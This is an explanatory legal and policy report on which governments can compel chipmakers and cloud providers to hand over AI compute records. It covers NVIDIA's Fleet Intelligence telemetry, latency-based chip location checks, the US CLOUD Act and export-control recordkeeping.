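# Foreign government access to compute records held by multinational chipmakers and cloud providers

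## What compute records do chipmakers and cloud providers hold?

Compute records are the data that chipmakers and cloud providers keep on who bought advanced AI chips, where the chips run, who rents them and how heavily they are used. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A company that designs GPUs in California may sell them from Dublin, support them from Shanghai and monitor them in Singapore. Each country's government has some power over the company's offices and staff on its territory, and any of these governments may want the company's records.

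Governments want these records for different reasons. The United States restricts exports of its most capable chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, needs to find out where the chips end up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips into China over three months. A state subject to the controls could use the same records to learn how large a rival's clusters are, which firms rent them and roughly when a big training run began.

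Compelled access is the use of legal force, or the threat of it, by a state to make a company hand over data. The state directs its order at a custodian, a person or body that holds the records and can produce them in readable form. US courts ask whether a company has "possession, custody or control" of data, which includes data it can obtain as well as data it holds, wherever the data is stored. US law also protects content data (what a customer stores or sends) more strongly than non-content data (facts about the account and its use). Compute records exclude the customer's own files and models, so they are mostly non-content data. Some states resist foreign orders with blocking laws, which forbid people or companies to give data to a foreign authority, or to obey its orders, without domestic permission. Others impose data localization, which requires data, or a copy of it, to stay inside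 the country. When a court's order conflicts with another state's law, the court may give weight to that state's laws and interests, a practice called comity.

### Five kinds of record

Different companies create and keep different compute records, and a state that obtains one kind may still lack the piece it needs from another.

| Record | Who creates it | Who keeps it | What a rival state could learn |
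|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping | Chipmaker, server maker, distributor, freight company | Each keeps its own file | Who bought how many chips of which model, and the first delivery address |
| Customer identity and ownership | The seller or cloud provider that screens the customer | The same company, and sometimes the chipmaker | Who stands behind a buyer or tenant, including a foreign parent |
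| Billing and usage | Cloud provider | Cloud provider and its accounting contractors | How many chips a tenant rents, for how long and at what cost |
| Telemetry | Software on the server that holds the chips | The operator, and the chipmaker if it hosts the monitoring service | Cluster size, network layout, signs of training |
| Location checks | Whoever runs the servers that exchange signals with the chip | The same body, the operator and any regulator that audits them | The country or region where a chip sits, and whether it has moved |

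Sales and shipping files are good evidence of a chip's first delivery but don't reliably show where it goes afterward. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips from a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another country that imported them legally. They relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. The last recipient in the chipmaker's file is then a company that can no longer be reached. Site visits after shipment can catch some of this smuggling, and each visit creates another record.

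Companies further down the supply chain, often much less known than the chipmaker, hold the identity files on customers. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He complained that the remote-access rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed screening, background checks and know-your-customer due diligence. Identity files normally contain registration papers and the names of owners and directors, which connect an innocuous company name to a parent in another country.

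Cloud providers hold the billing records. A provider that charges by the chip-hour has to know which account rented which machines and when, so its invoices form a dated record of each tenant's larger projects. Many of the relevant providers are neoclouds, cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A chipmaker that sells to a neocloud doesn't need to see those invoices, and may know the neocloud well but know nothing about its tenants.

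Telemetry, unlike the records above, consists of readings that hardware or its software sends automatically, such as utilization, power draw, faults and network address. Operators have long collected these readings for their own use, but it is newer for a chipmaker to receive them from its customers' machines.

### Following the data through Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service that NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, offers free of charge for its data-center GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator logs in to NGC, NVIDIA's cloud portal, creates an enrolment token and installs a small program called an agent on each server that holds GPUs. One command links the agent to NVIDIA's service, and the server appears on the dashboard within about five minutes. The agent then streams its readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA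 manages. The customer views its machines through the dashboard, which NVIDIA also hosts, and can download an inventory as a spreadsheet. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change the period.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields that the agent collects and gives a reason for each. Some fields describe the machine, and the agent sends them once or whenever they change: hostname, public and private network addresses, time of last boot, and the model, serial number and unique identifier of every GPU. The others are continuous measurements, including power, temperature, memory use, traffic over NVLink (the fast connection between GPUs), and the share of time that the tensor cores (the circuits that do most of the computation in deep learning) are busy.

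These are ordinary operational records that an engineer would want for keeping a cluster running, but an intelligence analyst could also learn a good deal from them. Counting distinct serial numbers gives the size of the fleet. NVIDIA collects private addresses partly because they group machines on the same internal network, so they also help show which machines form one cluster. If several thousand GPUs start within minutes of one another, keep their tensor cores busy for six weeks and exchange heavy traffic throughout, they are probably training a large model, whereas activity on chips that serve users tends to vary with the time of day. NVIDIA also lists half-precision tensor work, which is common in both training and inference, separately from integer tensor work, which it associates with running compressed models. These conclusions are inferred, and an unusual workload could mislead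 the analyst.

The list has no field for the tenant's name. NVIDIA notes that energy counters can help show which tenants use the most power, but this requires a file matching machines to tenants, which the neocloud holds. If an operator puts customers' names in its hostnames, anyone who can see the hostnames can make the match without that file.

A separate step, attestation, checks whether the chip is what it appears to be. The agent measures the GPU's configuration, and the GPU signs the measurements with a certificate backed by NVIDIA's root key. A second NVIDIA service compares the signed measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but does not support attestation on Hopper, the oldest of the three.

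It seems safest to treat NVIDIA as a custodian of the readings, alongside the customer. When NVIDIA first described the tool in December 2025, it called the telemetry "customer managed" and stressed that the software could not change anything on the chip. It also published plans to release the agent's source code, and later did so, which lets customers check what leaves their machines. These assurances address the fear of a remote off switch, which China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about, but they do little for confidentiality. Although the tool is read-only, it still sends a copy of the readings to NVIDIA's servers, and the open code on the customer's side doesn't show who opens that copy later. Neither the user guide nor the post announcing general release describes a customer-held key that would stop NVIDIA from reading the data, and the post says the service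 gathers anonymous fault data across all installations.

### How network delay gives an approximate location

The Fleet Intelligence dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones". According to the user guide, a new machine appears with no zone assigned, and the customer then picks the data center or country, so a smuggler could choose a false location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* interpreted the zones to mean that the software can detect a GPU's physical location, but the user guide does not support this.

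Network data gives better evidence of a chip's location. The public IP address is a rough guide, but an operator can route traffic through another country, and communication delay is harder to fake. In *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, an NVIDIA official said the company's location verification software would use the delay in communicating with its servers to estimate where a chip is, about as well as other internet-based services can.

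The general method works as follows. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a key that only it should hold, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the fastest possible signal speed, the distance *d* between server and chip obeys

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in a vacuum. Suppose a signal takes 4 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to a chip and back. The chip is then at most 400 kilometers away if the signal traveled over fiber, and at most 600 even at the vacuum speed. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore and would require a round trip of at least 25 milliseconds, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra. More landmarks narrow the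 area, because the chip must lie within the circle around each one.

Without cheating, the delay can't fall below the physical minimum, so a quick reply rules out distant places. A slow reply proves very little, because congestion, detours and slow processing all lengthen the delay. Satellite positioning would be more precise in the open, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often fail to get through data-center walls and that attackers can spoof them.

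Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, a figure it takes at third hand from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is usually precise enough to tell countries apart, but not neighboring data centers. Coverage looks affordable. IAPS estimated that it would require 100 to 500 new landmark servers near major data centers, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

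Location checks based on response delay depend on keeping each chip's key secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract it. A machine in Singapore could then answer for a GPU in Shenzhen, and the delays would be consistent with a GPU in Singapore. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by small differences in its hardware, which worked with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Delay measurements also don't show who is using a chip, so a GPU that never leaves Singapore can spend all its time working for a customer in Beijing.

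The field list NVIDIA has published for the agent in its own version has no entry for delay or coordinates. NVIDIA's servers may time the exchange instead, in which case the location record would be created at NVIDIA and would never exist on the customer's machine. Where the record is created matters more than the 20 miles in working out which governments can demand it.

### From an opt-in tool to a requirement

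In December 2025, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software was optional for customers, so smugglers would not install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that by 6 November 2026 computing providers in the region had to register with the system to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for non-US neoclouds generally, and described it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". The company said the tool currently covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. At the time, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips.

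Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA gave no start date or list of chip models for the requirement and did not say what happens to an operator that refuses. The company did not publish the size of its installed base, so readers cannot convert 100,000 into a percentage of it. NVIDIA also did not say whether BIS will receive data outside audits. Its wording suggests that the neocloud presents the evidence and BIS inspects it, but NVIDIA's service also holds the data, so BIS could ask NVIDIA if it wanted more than the neocloud provided.

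These records are officially intended for the United States, but nothing in the design prevents others from reading them. When one database holds a year of serial numbers, addresses and activity readings, any government with power over someone who can open it has a reason to seek access.

### An example vendor, and a way to count exposure

In a hypothetical example, a vendor designs AI chips in California and runs a monitoring service much like Fleet Intelligence. Its telemetry database is on servers in the United States. A subsidiary in Shanghai employs support engineers who answer customers during Asian working hours and have logins to the whole database. A subsidiary in Dublin sells to European customers and keeps their contracts, but its staff have no such logins. One of the vendor's customers, a neocloud in Singapore, can see its own machines on the dashboard. One of the neocloud's tenants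 has a parent company in Beijing.

That last tenant gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to seek these records. US officials would like to know whether a Chinese group is renting chips it could not buy, and Chinese officials would like to know how much US officials can see.

A simple count shows which states can reach a given record. It comes from no statute or court and is offered only as bookkeeping. First list everyone who can produce the record in readable form. Then, for each name on the list, write down every state that can coerce that person or company. The union of those states is the set that can reach the record:

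states that can reach a record = union, over every custodian, of the states that can coerce that custodian.

The United States and China can each coerce people who are able to produce everything in the vendor's telemetry database, and Singapore can do so for one customer's share. The United States can coerce the engineers in California and their employer. China can coerce the support engineers in Shanghai, whose logins open the same tables. The Singapore neocloud can export the records of its own machines. The Dublin staff cannot produce anything from this database, so they do not give Ireland access. The Beijing-owned tenant has no dashboard login and gives no additional government access, but it could produce its own invoices, so a count for billing records would have to include it.

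If the vendor moves the database to Dublin and hires local staff to run it, Ireland gains a direct route to the records because people there can now produce them. No state loses its route, since the California engineers, the Shanghai engineers and the neocloud all keep their access. If the vendor instead leaves the servers in the United States and cancels the Shanghai logins, China loses its direct route. The server's location is one of several factors that matter, since a state can seize a machine or give orders to the people who maintain it. Encryption can make location matter less, because a data-center operator that holds only encrypted disks and no key cannot produce anything readable.

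Deciding whether a state can "coerce" access is difficult. Ireland might order the Dublin subsidiary to request a copy from California. China might threaten the parent company's sales, whether or not anyone in China has a login. Whether such pressure puts a state on the list depends on what its law allows, whether the parent would give in, and what any other state would do to stop it. A cautious vendor would do the count twice, once considering only the people a state can order directly and once adding those it can pressure through a subsidiary or a threat to sales.

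## When does the US CLOUD Act reach records stored abroad?

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 is the best-known US law on compelled access to data abroad. It requires certain technology companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It amended the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs how US investigators obtain customers' data from communications and computing companies. If the example vendor moved its telemetry database from California to Dublin, a US prosecutor could still get the data, though possibly not through the CLOUD Act.

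### The Microsoft Ireland dispute

In December 2013, Microsoft received a US warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drug investigation. It handed over the data it held on US servers but refused to produce emails stored on its server in Ireland. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire trace the arguments that followed in their paper *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues*. Microsoft relied on the presumption that US statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. The government replied that this kind of warrant works like a subpoena, an order to produce documents. It argued that only the company's control of the data should matter, because the company gathers the data itself and hands it over in the United States.

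The government took that argument from older cases about business records. In the early 1980s, a grand jury (a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges) subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for customer records from the bank's branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. An appeals court upheld the subpoena. In the Marc Rich case, prosecutors subpoenaed a Swiss commodities trader's records through its New York subsidiary. The court held that whether documents had to be produced depended on who controlled them, not where they were kept.

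The federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in 2016, reasoning that Congress had chosen the word "warrant", that a warrant's reach traditionally stops at the border, and that the subpoena cases did not extend to customers' private emails. At least five federal courts elsewhere disagreed. In February 2018 the FBI could not obtain data from the Gmail account of Michael Cohen, President Trump's former lawyer, because it was stored on servers outside the country. The CLOUD Act became law on 23 March, while the Microsoft case was before the Supreme Court. *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0* (Daskal 2018) explains that the Act made the case moot. The FBI got a new warrant for the Cohen data in April, after the Act had taken effect.

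Section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code ended the Microsoft dispute by requiring providers to preserve and disclose communications and customer records within their "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. This probably changed little for compute records. The dispute was about the content of emails, and the New York court had not overruled the subpoena cases, so prosecutors already had a good argument that they could obtain business records held abroad.

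### Warrants, court orders and subpoenas

The CLOUD Act did not change the legal process required to obtain each kind of data. *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (U.S. Code, § 2703) sets those rules, which become stricter as the data becomes more private.

Investigators generally need a warrant to obtain content, which a judge issues on probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. The statute's text still allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for some stored content if the customer receives notice. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and the Justice Department changed its practice to match.

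For most other account records, investigators need a court order. To get one, they must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are "relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation". This standard is easier to meet than probable cause, but it requires a judge and an open criminal investigation, so a regulator with a general interest in where chips are could not use it.

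A subpoena is enough to obtain basic subscriber data. A grand jury, or an agency with the statutory power, can issue one without showing probable cause. Basic subscriber data consists of the subscriber's name, address, connection records or session times, length and type of service, subscriber number or assigned network address, and means of payment, including bank account numbers.

The following table sorts a cloud provider's records by the least demanding legal process that would compel their disclosure. It is based on the text of the statute because no court appears to have classified GPU rental records.

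| Record | Least process needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name, address, start date and type of service | Subpoena | On the statutory list |
| Card or bank account that pays the bills | Subpoena | On the list |
| Assigned network addresses and login times | Subpoena | On the list |
| Ownership file naming directors and a foreign parent | Court order | The list covers the subscriber's own name, not its owner's |
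| Itemized invoices showing chip-hours and cost | Court order | The list covers how a tenant pays, not how much |
| Telemetry the provider takes from its own servers | Court order | It describes the use of the service |
| Location checks | Court order, probably | They describe the equipment, not a message |
| Tenant's files and models (not compute records) | Warrant | Content |

Two rows are open to argument. A six-week GPU rental might count as a "session", in which case a subpoena would reveal how long a training run lasted. A provider might also argue that location data requires a warrant, because the Supreme Court required one in 2018 for phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been. That analogy looks weak, because the location of a chip in a rack doesn't show where any person has been.

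The weaker tiers are still useful to investigators. A subpoena for the name and bank account behind a cloud tenancy may be enough to start tracing a hidden parent company. Investigators do not have to notify the tenant when they collect non-content records. They can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek an order. If the customer shortened its retention period after such a request, the preserved copy would not be erased.

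### Is a chipmaker a provider?

Section 2713 applies only to providers of two kinds of service. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes an "electronic communication service" as one that gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". *Definitions for chapter* defines a "remote computing service" as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Congress wrote both definitions in 1986, when a business might send its payroll to another company's mainframe.

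The Stored Communications Act defines a remote computing service as the provision "to the public" of computer storage or processing services, which closely fits a cloud company that rents out GPUs. Section 2703 covers records about a service's customers, so it covers the company's invoices even though its billing system is not itself a service to anyone. It is less clear whether the definition covers a neocloud that builds a single cluster for a single AI laboratory under a private contract, because the neocloud could argue that it offers nothing to the public.

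A chipmaker's sales ledger falls outside both definitions, because the chipmaker keeps it for its own purposes and selling hardware gives the buyer neither a communications channel nor rented storage. If the chipmaker also ran a cloud, the Act would cover its records on cloud customers, but probably not its files on people who only bought chips.

The hosted telemetry dashboard is much harder to classify. It is arguably a remote computing service, because the vendor stores and processes its customers' readings. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence to its data-center customers generally, which looks like an offer to the public, and neither definition mentions a price. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), a Canadian report critical of the Act, reads both definitions broadly, counting software-as-a-service as remote computing, along with insurers and banks that host secure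 messages.

The claim that a dashboard is an electronic communication service is weaker, because customers use it to send readings only to the vendor. If that were enough, almost any company with a website would qualify. The claim would be stronger for a dashboard with a built-in messaging tool.

A vendor could also argue that its own use of the data takes it outside the Stored Communications Act. When a man awaiting trial for his brother's murder sought social media data from Meta and Snap, the companies invoked the Act's limits on disclosure. A state appeals court held, in a decision published by California Courts, that the companies' "ability to access and use their customers' information" took them outside those limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), lists it as pending before the California Supreme Court. The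 Chamber and the digital rights group EFF have both urged that court to keep such companies under the Act. A California ruling would not bind federal courts, and the case was about users' messages, not telemetry. The reasoning would still fit a chipmaker that studies its customers' telemetry for patterns of faults, as NVIDIA does in anonymous form.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a hardware telemetry service meets either definition. Congress could settle this. Pell, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has proposed a statutory definition of "processing services" that would suit modern systems.

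Whether the dashboard is a remote computing service matters more for the vendor's protection than for the government's reach. If it is, investigators need at least a court order for most of what it holds; otherwise, they can try an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which also reaches records abroad under the Bank of Nova Scotia cases. So a vendor that persuades a court that the CLOUD Act does not apply may make its telemetry easier to get.

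A vendor could even argue that the government needs a warrant to get the readings. The statute defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of signals or data, so readings that a customer's server sends to the vendor for storage might be content, even though a cloud provider's readings from its own servers are not. The rule for stored content applies only if the provider is authorized to use it solely for storage and processing, so the argument would be strongest for a vendor that gave up analyzing the readings for itself. It would be weaker for location signals, because the definition excludes communications from tracking devices.

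### Which company controls a record abroad?

Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control" in the CLOUD Act, so Hemmings and colleagues turned to decades of decisions on the same phrase in the federal rules for gathering evidence. They sort those decisions by legal control, which comes from ownership or a contractual right to the data, and day-to-day control, which comes from handling the data in practice. A company with a great deal of either usually has to produce the data, and a moderate amount of both may also be enough.

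A US company almost certainly controls the records of its foreign branches and wholly owned foreign subsidiaries. Its control is less certain when it owns only part of a foreign company. Hemmings and colleagues suggest, by analogy with US banking law, that a 25 percent stake could be enough and that a stake below 5 percent probably would not be, but they do not expect courts to adopt fixed thresholds.

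A subsidiary does not automatically control its parent's records. A Missouri court ordered a US subsidiary to produce documents from its German parent because the two had interlocking management and the subsidiary had obtained documents on request before. A Connecticut court refused a similar demand in 2006, partly because the US company did not need the parent's documents for its business or routinely receive them. The Justice Department has asserted that the analysis is the same "regardless of corporate structure", but Hemmings and colleagues disagree and read the cases as treating structure as one factor among several.

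Routine access to records can amount to control, even without ownership. A US contractor that regularly processes a British company's personnel files can probably be made to produce them. A court is much less likely to find control if the contract merely allows the contractor to open a database and it has never done so. Similarly, a chipmaker's contractual right to audit a neocloud is weak evidence that it controls the neocloud's tenant files if it has never used that right. Quarterly audits would be stronger evidence.

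Courts also tend to read the phrase more broadly when the company is a suspect, because it has a motive to hide evidence. A chipmaker that investigators treat as a witness to smuggling can expect a narrower reading than one they suspect of helping the smugglers.

The Act reaches a foreign provider only if US courts have jurisdiction over it, which is a separate issue from whether it controls the data. The constitutional test for jurisdiction requires "minimum contacts" with the United States. The law firm CMS, in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, considers a European company that sells to US customers to be within reach. It also cites, without presenting it as settled law, a suggestion in a Dutch National Cyber Security Centre paper that a European company might be exposed merely by employing US nationals with access to the data.

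### How a provider can challenge a demand

The CLOUD Act created a motion to quash (cancel) or modify a demand, but it does not help with most compute records because it covers only the content of communications. The provider must file within 14 days and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". To qualify, a government must have an executive agreement with the United States and give providers similar rights in its own courts. The judge must also find that the interests of justice favor the provider.

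A cloud company facing a demand for billing data or telemetry therefore needs other grounds to contest it. It can ask a judge to narrow a court order that is "unusually voluminous" or imposes an undue burden, and it can oppose a grand jury subpoena as "unreasonable or oppressive". A year of readings from thousands of chips is voluminous, but software can export them in bulk, which weakens the claim of burden. The company can also ask for comity under ordinary case law, which the CLOUD Act preserved. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has had to test this in court.

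The Justice Department's own policies place some limits on prosecutors. According to CMS, a US prosecutor who seeks data held abroad must first get approval from the department's Office of International Affairs. Officials also told Hemmings and colleagues that the department prefers, where possible, to ask the data's owner before going to the owner's service provider. The department can change these policies without Congress.

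The tenant has almost no part in the process and may never learn of the demand. Section 2703 bars lawsuits against a provider for complying. Some cloud companies promise to notify customers or redirect investigators to them, but only where the law permits.

### The agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make executive agreements with other countries that allow each side's investigators to send orders directly to the other's providers. Before these agreements, investigators usually had to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks the other to collect the evidence. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have concluded such agreements.

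The US-UK CLOUD Act agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and each country promised not to target the other's residents, according to Nextgov's *US, UK reach CLOUD Act agreement* (2019). It came into force in October 2022. The Office of International Affairs checks each American order and sends it directly to the British provider, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Landmark US-UK Data Access Agreement Enters Force* (2022).

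British investigators have used the agreement heavily, but rarely for stored data. They had made 20,142 requests to US providers by October 2024, according to Lawfare, which drew on the Justice Department's report to Congress. Of these, 20,105 came under the Investigatory Powers Act and were mostly wiretap orders, and 37 were orders for stored communications data. Richard Salgado gave Congress a favorable account of the same report, judging that many of the Act's goals seemed within reach (Salgado, *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, 2025).

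The agreements matter less for compute records than these totals suggest. They exist mainly to lift a US restriction on giving the content of communications to foreign governments. The Stored Communications Act also limits the disclosure of non-content records, but those limits apply to demands from a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a US federal, state or local body. A US cloud company could therefore choose to give its billing file to a British agency without violating the Act, even if there were no agreement.

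### How often the United States obtains enterprise data stored abroad

Company reports show few disclosures of business customers' content from abroad. The table combines CMS's summary for late 2024 with Microsoft's *MSFT GRR Enterprise One Pager H1 2025* and its published figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Law enforcement requests for enterprise data, worldwide | Non-US enterprise customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement |
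|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 173 | 5, none in the EU or EFTA |
| January to June 2025 | 168 | 5, one in the EU |
| July to December 2025 | 190 | 3, one in the EU or EFTA |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported that it disclosed no enterprise or government customers' content stored outside the US to the US government from 2020, when it began counting, through the first half of 2025. Demands for consumer data are far more common. Microsoft received 5,587 such US demands in the second half of 2025, including 115 warrants for content stored abroad.

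These numbers support the claim that US investigators rarely take foreign companies' files from the large clouds. They are poor evidence about compute records because the cross-border counts cover only content. Microsoft had to disclose non-content data in 49 enterprise cases in the second half of 2025, but its summary does not show how many involved foreign customers or records held abroad. Microsoft reports national security demands separately. Its "enterprise" category generally covers customers with more than 50 seats, so it may leave out small companies. Neither Microsoft nor AWS can report on subpoenas that investigators send to chipmakers or neoclouds.

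### A misread law, or the end of data residency?

Jennifer Daskal, a former Justice Department and White House official, argues that critics have mistaken the Act for a new surveillance power. In *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (2026), she points out that it only clarified that the location of data is irrelevant, and left the standards and process for compelling disclosure unchanged. She thinks the Act has achieved too little. Talks with the EU and Canada have stalled, and Britain has used its agreement to support a demand that Apple decrypt data. She wants Congress to allow agreements with bodies such as the EU, forbid the use of agreements for decryption orders, and write into law the policy that gives businesses more control over their own data. Microsoft argues against alarm, reporting in *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* that disclosures of foreign enterprise content to US law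 enforcement amount to 0.008 percent of the demands it receives.

Other countries also claim access to data stored abroad. Belgian courts required Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence because they offered services in Belgium, which is a looser test than control of the data. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, and OVH has applied for judicial review.

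The Balsillie Papers report reaches a harsher conclusion from the same statute. It argues that if control determines whether a US order reaches data, a promise to keep the data in Canada offers no protection as long as a US company can retrieve it. Many "sovereign" cloud products keep central logins and remote administration, which are evidence of control. The report adds that customers get no notice and cannot contest an order, and that US courts applying comity usually favor US investigators.

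Daskal and the Balsillie report agree that storage location does not limit a US order, but they differ on how much protection the legal process offers. For compute records, the Balsillie report's more skeptical view is stronger. The warrant requirement and the special motion to quash protect content, and the reassuring statistics also cover content, so they do little for a customer worried about its usage records. But the Balsillie report overstates its case when it treats corporate separation and internal access limits as nearly worthless. The Connecticut decision shows that a US company without routine access to a foreign parent's documents can defeat a demand for them.

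### The result for the example vendor

Suppose US prosecutors in a criminal smuggling investigation want to know who is using the example vendor's chips in Singapore. They can get the telemetry from the vendor, even if it is stored in a database in Dublin, because the vendor is a California company with legal and day-to-day control of the data. If the dashboard is a remote computing service, the prosecutors need a court order, or a warrant if the readings count as content. If it isn't, they can use a subpoena.

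The CLOUD Act does not cover the sales contracts in Dublin, because the vendor does not hold them as a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services. An ordinary subpoena to the California parent would probably reach them. The same is true of customer files that the Shanghai subsidiary keeps, although Chinese law may forbid the subsidiary to send them.

The prosecutors still do not have the name of the tenant with a parent in Beijing. The Singapore neocloud holds it, and the vendor neither owns the neocloud nor handles its tenant records. The neocloud is almost certainly a remote computing service, so if it sells enough in the United States to give US courts jurisdiction, a subpoena can obtain the tenant's name and bank account, and a court order can obtain the ownership file showing the link to Beijing. If it has no US business, the CLOUD Act does not reach it. Singapore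 has no executive agreement with the United States, so the prosecutors would then have to ask its government for help or use the neocloud's need for American chips as leverage.

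## Which other US powers reach chip and cloud records?

Export controls let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ask a chipmaker for its sales files without going to a judge or opening a criminal case. They also apply to foreign cloud companies that have US-designed chips but no US business. For sales and location data, export controls and ordinary subpoenas usually matter more than the CLOUD Act, which covers only providers of communications and remote computing. The United States can also seek these records through intelligence law and congressional inquiries.

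| Power | What triggers it | Who issues it | Whom it binds abroad | Is the customer told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control records request | A transaction in controlled goods | A BIS official | Anyone the export rules require to keep records | Nobody has to tell it |
| End-use check | A shipment BIS wants to verify | BIS, with the host government's consent | The company that has the chips | Yes, if it has the chips |
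| Grand jury subpoena | A criminal investigation | A prosecutor | Companies under US jurisdiction, for records they control | The recipient usually may tell it, but need not |
| Section 702 directive | Foreign intelligence on a non-American abroad | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence | Service providers under US jurisdiction | No |
| Congressional demand | A committee's inquiry | A committee or its chair | In practice, companies with a US presence | Often, because many demands are public |

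### The records that exporters must keep

Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook, requires a company that exports advanced chips to keep a file on each transaction, including contracts, correspondence, financial records and internal notes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping* (2021) applies this duty to exports from the United States and to any later reexport or diversion that the company knows about. In mid-2026, BIS also listed 62 provisions that generate such records, including one on the form for vetting chip designers.

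BIS's *Period of retention* requires the company to keep the file for five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself, any known reexport or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a company exported a chip to Singapore in 2024 and learns that someone diverted it to China in 2026, it must keep the file until 2031. Fleet Intelligence, by comparison, deletes its readings after a year unless the customer changes the setting.

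An authorized BIS official can ask for these records. BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* says that companies in the United States must pay to produce them and that the agency encourages voluntary cooperation. If a company refuses, BIS can issue an administrative subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. People outside the United States who have a duty to keep records must also produce them on request, although a US court may be unable to enforce this against a company with no US assets. BIS does not need probable cause or the "specific and articulable facts" that a court order under the Stored Communications Act requires.

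Part 762 clearly covers a chipmaker's sales ledger. Its coverage of telemetry is less certain, because a GPU temperature reading doesn't normally concern an export. But if a chipmaker uses telemetry to investigate a suspected diversion, the resulting notes and reports probably belong in the export file.

If the telemetry dashboard counts as a remote computing service, the Stored Communications Act would prevent the vendor from giving customer records to BIS merely because BIS asked. BIS could get basic subscriber data with an administrative subpoena, but it would need a court order or the customer's consent to get the rest. The vendor could write that consent into its terms of service, so that customers must give it to get the chips.

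### End-use checks and the Megaspeed investigation

BIS also inspects chips in person. In an end-use check, its officers visit a buyer to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used for the purpose it declared. The officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's agreement. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can make US goods harder for the company to get. After a further 60 days, it can add the company to the Entity List, which bars most exports of US goods to it.

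The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips, shows how these powers work together. A joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the chronology. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

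On 1 December 2026, Reuters reported that US prosecutors had sent subpoenas to NVIDIA. According to the story as carried by AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), the prosecutors were treating NVIDIA as a witness and wanted information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro Computer. NVIDIA said it cooperates with "all government requests for information".

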